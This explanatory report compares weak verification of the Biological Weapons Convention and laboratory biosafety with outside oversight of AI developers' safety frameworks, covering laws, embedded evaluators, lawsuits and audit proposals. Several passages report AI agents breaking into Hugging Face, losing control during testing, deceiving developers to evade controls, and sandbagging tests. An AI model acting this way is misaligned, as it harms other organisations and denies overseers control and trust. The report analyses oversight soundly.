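The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. When governments negotiated it around 1970, the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and Western governments accepted a treaty without them. The Soviet Union then joined the convention and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

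Members exchange annual reports about their laboratories and biodefence work, but many don't send one and nobody checks those that arrive. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia tried this in 2022, when it accused the United States of supporting military biological work at laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten Council members abstained. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) describes the Russian claims as disinformation. But the convention gave Ukraine no standard procedure for proving them false, an easily overlooked drawback of having no inspections.

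### The protocol that failed in 2001

Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. A group of government experts examined 21 possible ways to check compliance, some on site and some from a distance, and reported in 1993 that some would strengthen the convention. Negotiators then spent several years on a legally binding protocol. The draft would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories, allowed visits to some of them, and let a state request an investigation if it suspected a breach.

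In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it would not catch anyone determined to cheat, while visits would put the secrets of biodefence programmes and drug companies at risk. The negotiators worked by consensus, so one country's refusal was enough to block it. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that several delegations wanted to continue without American agreement, but the consensus rule prevented them.

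The strongest technical objection to inspections is that permitted and banned work can look alike. Fluegel points out that the same equipment and processes can produce a medicine or a weapon, and that some experts on the convention increasingly believe true verification may be impossible. Inspectors also cannot settle the question by measuring stocks, as they can with plutonium.

Even a fairly accurate inspection would produce many false alarms. Suppose 10,000 sites around the world could make a biological weapon and 10 of them are doing so. Suppose an inspection raises suspicion at 90% of the guilty sites and at 5% of the innocent ones. Inspectors who visited every site would suspect nine guilty sites and about 500 innocent ones, so fewer than 2% of their suspicions would be right. Each false alarm could lead to a diplomatic dispute or a second, more intrusive visit to a company with trade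 secrets.

Supporters of verification reply that inspectors do not have to settle the matter in one visit. Their best example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq told UN inspectors that its Al Hakam plant made animal feed, and the equipment was consistent with that claim. The inspectors then traced Iraq's imports of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, and found that Iraq had bought about 40 tonnes, far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam.

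So outsiders can uncover a hidden programme, even in a building with a plausible peaceful use. But the inspectors in Iraq needed four years, despite having powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country and that no government would accept voluntarily. Inspectors with weaker powers under a treaty might still deter some cheating by making it harder to hide, but they could not certify that a country had no biological weapons.

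How much weaker verification could be and still be worth having is partly a political question. CBW Events' *The WG6 halfway point and setting the scene for compliance and verification* (2025) notes that doubling spending on verification does not double confidence in it. It adds that nobody has thoroughly re-examined the science since the 1993 report. Genetic sequencing and the analysis of trade records have improved enormously since then, so the old conclusions may be too pessimistic about what inspectors could detect, though these methods don't reveal intent.

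### The current talks and the American AI proposal

The convention's members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. It also works by consensus.

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was a surprise because the United States had resisted verification since 2001, and Russia called the idea "brilliant". But according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), an article by a veteran observer of the convention's meetings, Trump spent less than two minutes of the speech on the subject and his government published no plan.

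American officials gave more detail on 15 December, at a lunchtime event during the treaty's annual meeting in Geneva (UNODA, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats*, 2025). Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments complete their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Trench reports that he mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how officials would make sure that such a system worked, the speakers avoided the question.

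Fluegel agrees that AI will not solve the problem but thinks critics have focused too much on technical details. He thinks the speech mattered because it suggested that Washington might support a stronger treaty, and that diplomats should have used it quickly. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI cannot create a verification system that states have not agreed to, but could help them collect and compare the information they already share.

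Software might detect, for example, that a country imports far more growth medium than its declared laboratories need, which is roughly how inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological weapons program. It would also produce false alarms, and inspectors would still need permission to visit sites to find out which alarms were real.

The proposal has had little visible effect on the talks. The United States submitted no paper on it to the working group, which ended its December 2025 session with agreement on only about half of its draft report. The annual meeting that followed lasted one day because Russia blocked its agenda.

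By February 2026, members had reached a clear consensus that the next review conference, in 2027, should create a new group on compliance and verification, but they disagreed about what it should discuss. The United States wanted to limit the group to the convention's first two articles, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy any they have, while many others wanted a wider scope. In August the United States also questioned the draft's references to "legally binding" measures.

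CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of the August session delegates had agreed 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, including almost all of the points on what the verification group might discuss. However, the agreement on each part lapses if members do not adopt the whole text. Iran and Russia have raised the most objections. The final session is due on 7–11 December 2026, and Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process "risks imploding" if that session fails. If it succeeds, members will set up another group to discuss verification, and inspections would still be years away.

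### The Wuhan sub-award

A funder can sometimes see more of a foreign laboratory than a diplomat can, because it can require access to records as a condition of funding. The best-known test of this approach is NIH's funding of the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

In 2014 NIH awarded EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit organisation in New York, a grant to study bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth passed about $600,000 of it to the institute over the next five years. EcoHealth had to send NIH a progress report every year and monitor its Chinese partner. Federal grant rules also required the institute to keep its records and give American officials access to them. NIH later added a condition that the scientists had to stop an experiment and tell NIH immediately if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the virus it came from.

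In January 2023 the HHS inspector general published an audit of three NIH awards to EcoHealth totalling about $8 million. One progress report, due in September 2019, had arrived almost two years late, and for most of that time NIH had not asked for it. NIH concluded that the report described an experiment in which a virus had grown by more than the permitted amount. EcoHealth disputed this, saying that it had reported the result in 2018 and that NIH's computer system had locked it out when it tried to submit the later report. The auditors also found $89,171 in improper spending and criticised NIH for improperly ending one of the grants in April 2020.

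NIH restored that grant in July 2020 but immediately suspended it. To lift the suspension, NIH required, among other conditions, that EcoHealth arrange for an outside team to inspect the Wuhan laboratory and its records. EcoHealth, a small New York charity, could not make a Chinese state institute accept inspectors, and the inspection never took place.

In November 2021 NIH made a narrower request, for the original laboratory notebooks and electronic files from the experiments in question. EcoHealth had no copies and forwarded the request to the Wuhan institute, which never supplied them. NIH therefore had only EcoHealth's summaries and could not check them against what the scientists had written at the time.

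The US government imposed sanctions slowly. NIH ended the institute's part of the grant in August 2022. HHS suspended the institute from federal funding in July 2023 and barred it for ten years that September. In January 2025, HHS also barred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years. The penalty was mild for the institute because it had received no money from this grant for several years and had Chinese funding. When the US government stopped paying the institute, it lost its main means of persuading it to hand over the notebooks.

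NIH has since tried to obtain such records earlier. In 2023 it announced that foreign partners would have to give the main grant holder access to notebooks and data at least once a year. This rule is better because a funder has the most influence while the partner still expects another payment. In May 2025 NIH stopped making new awards that included foreign sub-awards until it had a system for funding and tracking the foreign partners directly.

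The audit covered grant management and does not settle how COVID-19 began, which remains unresolved. NIH has said that the viruses described in the progress reports were genetically too distant from the pandemic virus to have become it. The missing notebooks are a serious breach of the grant's terms, but nobody outside the institute knows what they contain, so they are not evidence for either side of the debate over the pandemic's origin.

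### Good rules on paper

Outsiders who cannot visit a country's laboratories can at least read its rules. In its February 2026 comparison, GAO took ten basic steps from the American biosafety manual, such as assessing risks, training staff and tracking inventory. It then looked for similar language in the published laws and guidance of ten members of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the European Union and the African Union. The table shows six of the ten.

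| G20 member | Comparable | Somewhat comparable | Not comparable or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| European Union | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| China | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Australia | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| African Union | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The comparison measures only how closely a country's documents resemble the advisory American manual, so Japan's score does not mean that its laboratories are unregulated. GAO left out the general biosafety documents it found in Japan because they cover only genetically modified organisms, although officials said that research institutes generally take them into account for other work. Japan also has separate guidelines for high-risk organisms. Australia may score lower than it should because its states and territories have their own laws.

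GAO did not assess whether anyone follows or enforces these documents, or whether one country's standards were better than another's. China's documents matched most of the extra precautions that the United States requires for the most dangerous organisms and research, yet American officials could not get the notebooks of one Chinese laboratory. A foreign reader can confirm that China has a rule on inventories but cannot tell from the documents whether a laboratory in Wuhan keeps its inventory accurately.

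In November 2023, Philippe Sessou and colleagues assessed 96 laboratories in Benin, a member of the African Union, and they later published the results in the *Journal of Biosafety and Biosecurity*. According to EIN Presswire's *Adherence to biosafety and biosecurity protocols* (2026), a press release about the paper, the researchers used standard checklists and rated 42% of the laboratories as very high risk, 38% as high risk and only 5% as low risk. Most of the laboratories had no biosafety officer or standard operating manual, and many lacked safety cabinets, eyewash stations or handwashing sinks.

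Of the 96 laboratories, 93 were biomedical and three were veterinary. They reportedly store dangerous organisms ranging from tuberculosis bacteria to Ebola and Lassa viruses, though they were not a sample of high-containment laboratories. The ratings describe equipment and management rather than accidents, so they do not show how many people these laboratories have infected. Findings from one poor country also cannot be generalized to the rest of Africa or the world.

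Still, the researchers found problems, such as missing sinks, that they could not have found by comparing documents. Some of these problems would be cheap to fix. The US State Department paid for the survey through a fund for preventing the spread of weapons, and this foreign money helped the researchers examine 96 laboratories without a treaty. They could recommend new equipment and training but had no authority to make a laboratory change anything.

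## Who checks whether AI developers keep their safety commitments?

AI developers, like laboratories, write safety rules for themselves, but no public inspector routinely visits the developers to check whether they follow those rules. Outsiders have to rely on what a developer publishes, on evaluators it agrees to admit, or on records that a regulator or court forces it to hand over.

### What a safety framework promises

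A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Its safety framework is its published plan for preventing those models from causing a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or escaping the company's control. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

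The details vary, but a typical framework contains four promises:

1. The company will test each new model for dangerous capabilities, for example whether it could help a novice grow a pathogen.
2. It will compare the results with thresholds that it has set in advance.
3. If a model reaches a threshold, the company will have certain safeguards in place, such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security around its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).
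4. It will report what it found and did.

In some frameworks, the company also promises to stop developing or releasing a model if the safeguards aren't ready. This is the most important promise, and keeping it would cost the company the most money.

### Who can change the rules

A company can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched each level of capability with required safeguards, and that Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not provide them. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in the new version, which relies on a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's actions now depend partly on what its competitors do.

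The person who led the rewrite defended it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The post concedes that many people had understood the old policy as a promise to pause alone if necessary, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. It argues that one company gains little safety by stopping while its rivals continue. That may be right, but people who had relied on the pledge had no say when Anthropic withdrew it.

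Anthropic has kept changing its safety policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. The contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for two of the most serious dangers, models that automate AI research and models that help develop new biological or chemical weapons. The new thresholds may be better than the old ones, since the science is young, but a laboratory regulator would not let a laboratory redefine BSL-3 halfway through a project.

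Anthropic keeps a public log of its changes, which makes them easier to criticise. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also voluntarily moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. So a company without a binding pledge to pause may still slow down, but it decides when to do so and when its safeguards are good enough to resume.

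Anthropic also largely grades its own progress on the roadmap. One goal was to build an internal method of finding ways around the model's safeguards that worked at least as well as paying outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with its reward programmes for outsiders. The comparison is a sensible test, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result.

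### What the frameworks say about outside checks

The most detailed study of these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit organisation SaferAI. In December 2025, it scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing things that others in the industry already do.

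Independent oversight was largely missing. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, in which a team inside the company checks other teams' work. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause. If a company commits only to say that it "may consider" a step, an auditor cannot find it in breach for not taking that step. The frameworks also often did not make clear who had the final say on these decisions.

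SaferAI's own researchers helped design the standard used for these scores, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. The scores may therefore not reflect a company's practices, which could be excellent even if its document is vague, or the reverse.

Anthropic's policy at the time of the study promised that, about once a year, a third party would review whether the company had followed the policy's main procedures. The review would not cover whether the outcomes were safe, so a company could pass by running every test on schedule even if the tests were poor.

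Version 3 replaced this with outside review of the risk reports themselves, which is a more substantive check. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report in which the company argued that its models posed little catastrophic risk by automating AI research. METR published its review and then an updated version, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update described. Outside review can therefore change what a company tells the public, at least when the company cooperates. Because METR reviewed only one section, the company's other claims needed separate reviewers.

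Anthropic selects the reviewers. According to its record of changes, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors, has had the power to approve the selection and request reviews since April 2026. This is a useful internal check, though the trust is part of the company's governance. The August report also contains a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Claude is Anthropic's own model, so its review was not independent, even if it caught errors.

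### Scoring the promises

Several outside groups have tried to check whether companies kept their commitments. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) turned the commitments into a scoring guide and applied it to each company's public disclosures. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%.

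Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. But a company with excellent security may have good reasons to say little about it. A company that kept this promise without disclosing it could not be distinguished from one that ignored it, and the same problem affects every score based on public documents.

The promises made in Seoul are a little easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a document. At the May 2024 summit there, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. Stelling and colleagues counted 12 published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, so eight of the 20 companies had apparently not kept even the simplest part of their promise.

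It is harder to check whether a company followed its safety framework than whether it published one. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model but did not publish a detailed account of its safety tests until weeks later. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. Part of the dispute was over whether a release labelled "experimental" counted as a release, which the commitments did not specify.

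Safety indexes cover more ground but are less precise. For its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts to grade eight companies on safety, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a C+ each. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns for limits on advanced AI, but it published the evidence behind the grades. Because the index grades overall conduct, a company that promised little can keep every promise and still get a poor grade.

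### The law in December 2026

Governments have begun to turn some of these promises into legal duties. The table compares the main laws in the European Union, California and New York.

| Law | Who checks | What the developer must document | What it must publish | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Risk assessments, safeguards and serious incidents | A summary of its safety documents, in some cases | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
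| California's SB 53 | No inspector; the attorney general can sue | A framework, risks from internal use and serious incidents | The framework, and a report on each new model | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general can sue | A framework, and incidents within 72 hours | The framework | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

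The EU's powers are the strongest. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict a model or order it off the market. A company with annual revenue of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. These powers cover documents and models, but not the inspection of buildings.

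Most large developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice, a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. Signatories are also expected to get outside evaluations of the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company looks for qualified evaluators and cannot find any. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still applies to it.

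SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets each large developer write its own framework, and a developer that breaks its framework can be fined. The law requires the framework to describe how the company uses outside assessors, but it does not require an audit. Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation.

Companies therefore have a reason to be careful about which document carries legal weight. Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a complaint that Anthropic created a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy. According to the complaint, this document places no binding limits on how the company uses its models internally. If so, the policy the public reads and debates may differ from the one California can enforce.

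SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. The definition is narrow, and a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) could break into another company's computers without clearly meeting either condition. The incident reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot obtain them through records requests, which is how the Texas A&M infection was exposed.

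Two other California bills, both from 2025, concern auditors more than developers. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI models against safety standards, though certification would be voluntary. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, through which people could report misconduct. Neither bill, in its 2025 version, would have required a frontier developer to have an audit.

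Of the state laws above, only Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits, starting in 2028. The quality of these audits may vary widely depending on who chooses the auditors and how much they are allowed to see.

Congress could also weaken state laws considerably by overriding them. Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress, and the draft later leaked. Critics quoted by Mowshowitz said it would have replaced significant parts of state law and required the federal government to meet a very high standard before blocking a dangerous model.

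### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

The United States has no federal law on this, and the main development there has been a set of voluntary pledges. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same. On 29 September, leaders of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The accord encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, but the clause does not specify what the auditor may see or publish.

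A week after the September pledges, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for evaluators who have no other significant business with the company and whose payment does not depend on what they find. They also asked companies to host several organisations with different expertise and give them the same access as a highly privileged employee. They wanted evaluators to be protected from retaliation and able to publish their findings with only limited redactions.

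Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to approve reports. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

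Both companies have since made agreements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's role on 15 October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November. The table gives the terms that the organisations and news reports have disclosed.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models and safety practices | Employee-like access; METR publishes its risk assessments |
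| Accenture at Anthropic | Safety practices, with details unsettled when Anthropic announced the work | Anthropic pays; the companies also run a joint business group |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert the company's controls | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during its largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
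| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks. Several of these arrangements fall short of the open letter's conditions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture has other significant business with Anthropic, which the letter says an evaluator should not have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, which would be valuable help with safety but not an audit. He also mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire.

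In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a non-profit research group, warns that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. This restriction matters because the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July were running on experimental models inside OpenAI. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

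Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, may not publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a month. If Apollo cannot find this in the logs and OpenAI will not confirm it, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these limits as an essential part of the agreement. This right is a safeguard because readers can at least see where information is missing.

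Critics noted that these terms fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz thinks the programme may well satisfy the accord, which commits OpenAI to much less than Altman had pledged.

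Employees may also be afraid to speak. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reports. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even so, the dismissals might make colleagues hesitate to tell an evaluator anything awkward. SB 53 protects staff who take serious safety concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it does not list outside evaluators.

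The OpenAI pilots have just begun. Transluce's six-week pilot runs into January 2027 and Apollo Research's four-month pilot into the spring, so it is too early to say whether they will find anything OpenAI did not already know. Apollo warned in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work might "not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

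### Enforcement so far

No regulator seems to have fined a frontier developer for breaking its safety framework. The Commission has had its full powers only since August. It does not have to announce when it asks a company for information, so it may have made requests that are not public.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an early accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as "high" risk for cyberattacks. The company replied that the extra safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The case shows how hard it is to enforce a rule when the company that wrote it also interprets it.

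The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an inquiry into the major AI companies. It can do so without an AI law because a company that advertises safeguards it does not have may be deceiving its customers. Opening an inquiry does not mean the commission has found that any company did this.

California has gone furthest in investigating a developer. On 29 September its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face attack (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards, and answered the state's subpoenas mostly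 with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. According to the complaint, the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court. Its spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appeared to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major laboratory had found, and that the company had been transparent and would keep working with the attorney general. If the state's account is accurate, a public prosecutor with legal powers could not get a full list of incidents from the company, and a volunteer evaluator would probably do no better.

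The complaint's heading cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53, though the unfair competition law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other laws. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the total would be $200,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, but it could count far more violations, such as one for each customer misled. The attorney general also seeks more serious remedies. According to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026), he wants a judge to order changes to how the company works and to take any profits from the practices he calls risky.

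Four days earlier, four non-profits had filed a broader suit. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants and seeks court orders rather than damages. Lawsuits like these can force a company to produce internal records and answer questions under oath, but they are slow and usually begin only after something has gone wrong.

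### For and against compulsory audits

The best argument for compulsory audits is that a company can end or narrow a voluntary one just when it matters most. OpenAI, for example, decides whether Transluce gets more access. A company with bad news to hide has a strong reason to refuse access, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Pollution audits in Gujarat showed how serious this conflict of interest can be when the inspected company also pays the auditor. A law could give auditors a right to see records and require someone other than the company to choose and pay them.

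A law would also treat competitors alike. If only one company admits auditors, it bears the cost and the risk of leaks, while more secretive rivals avoid both. This may be why Amodei, who runs one of the companies that would face the audits, asked in November for mandatory testing and auditing by government agencies or licensed organisations. Mathur reports that Amodei's proposal would let regulators block a company from releasing a model, or even from training it or using it internally. Large companies may also find such rules easier to afford than small ones do, so their support does not prove that the rules are well designed.

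Opponents can reasonably ask what an auditor would check, since many current frameworks are too vague for anyone to fail. Fines for breaking them could even make things worse, because a company's lawyers would advise it to promise less, for example by changing "we will pause" to "we may consider pausing." To prevent companies from avoiding fines this way, the law would need to set minimum requirements. But legislators would then have to agree on what a safe company does, which researchers are still debating.

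Qualified auditors are also scarce. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would protect secrets but make the shortage worse. If every developer suddenly needed an annual audit, some would probably hire a general consultancy that worked from a checklist. A clean report from an auditor who didn't understand the technology could be more dangerous than no report, because customers and politicians might believe it.

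Security is a more difficult objection, because it is partly a safety argument. Each outsider with access to a model's weights or a list of its weaknesses could leak them or be hacked. Working on the company's premises and equipment, as Transluce will, reduces that risk. The restrictions on publication are harder to justify on security grounds, because reporting that a company skipped a test it had promised to run would not help anyone steal the model.

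Some politicians object to compulsory oversight altogether. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC, and does not want to hold back an industry that is driving economic growth. An audit need not slow a company much if auditors review records while work continues. Stopping training until the auditor is satisfied would slow the company a great deal, but it could prevent an accident during training rather than describe one afterwards.

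## Does laboratory inspection offer a model for verifying AI developers' claims?

A law could let auditors enter an AI company, but they would still need evidence of whether the company kept its promises. As with laboratory rules, some of those promises are much easier to check than others.

### What an outsider would need to see

Developers commonly claim that they tested a model before release, that its weights are secure, that a safeguard was working, and that they used an unreleased model only within stated limits.

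The claim about testing is probably the easiest to check. An auditor would need the test tasks, the dated results and proof that the company released the same model it tested. The company holds nearly all of this, though an outside evaluator may have some results. Genuine records can still mislead if the company tested an earlier version, reported only its most reassuring run or made little effort to draw out what the model could do. Repeating some of the tests on the released model would reveal the first two problems, but it might not reveal sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability.

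Security is harder to check because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the originals in place. An auditor could read the list of people with access, examine records of large data transfers and hire specialists to try to break in. The company's security team has most of these records, and a cloud provider may have others. If the specialists fail, that shows only that their methods did not work in the time they had.

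Outsiders can partly check a safeguard on a public product by sending requests that it should block. To find out whether it was working on a past date, they would need the company's settings and logs. The safeguard may also cover only some uses of the model. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI deliberately switched off the filters against hacking on its GPT-5.6 Sol model for the July evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. Testing the public product would not have revealed this.

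The claim about an unreleased model is the hardest to check, since outsiders cannot use the model. They would need a complete record of where each copy ran, which networks it could reach and what it did there. The company holds almost all of that record. The only independent evidence may be in the logs of an organisation whose computers the model entered, and that organisation may not know there is anything to look for.

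### The January 2026 proposal for AI audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside experts with access to confidential information check AI developers' claims. Some of the paper's 48 authors are from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably carry out some of the audits.

The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a model can do harm before it is released, as happened six months later in the Hugging Face attack.

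Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit know how much confidence to place in it.

| Level | Access | What auditors could find | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to the model, selected documents, some interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
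| 2: moderate | Months; samples of logs, past incidents, decision records, staff from several departments | Careless safety work, selective reporting of tests | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Years; all models and relevant staff, continuous monitoring | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
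| 4: very high | Continuous; several audit teams, unannounced visits, tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

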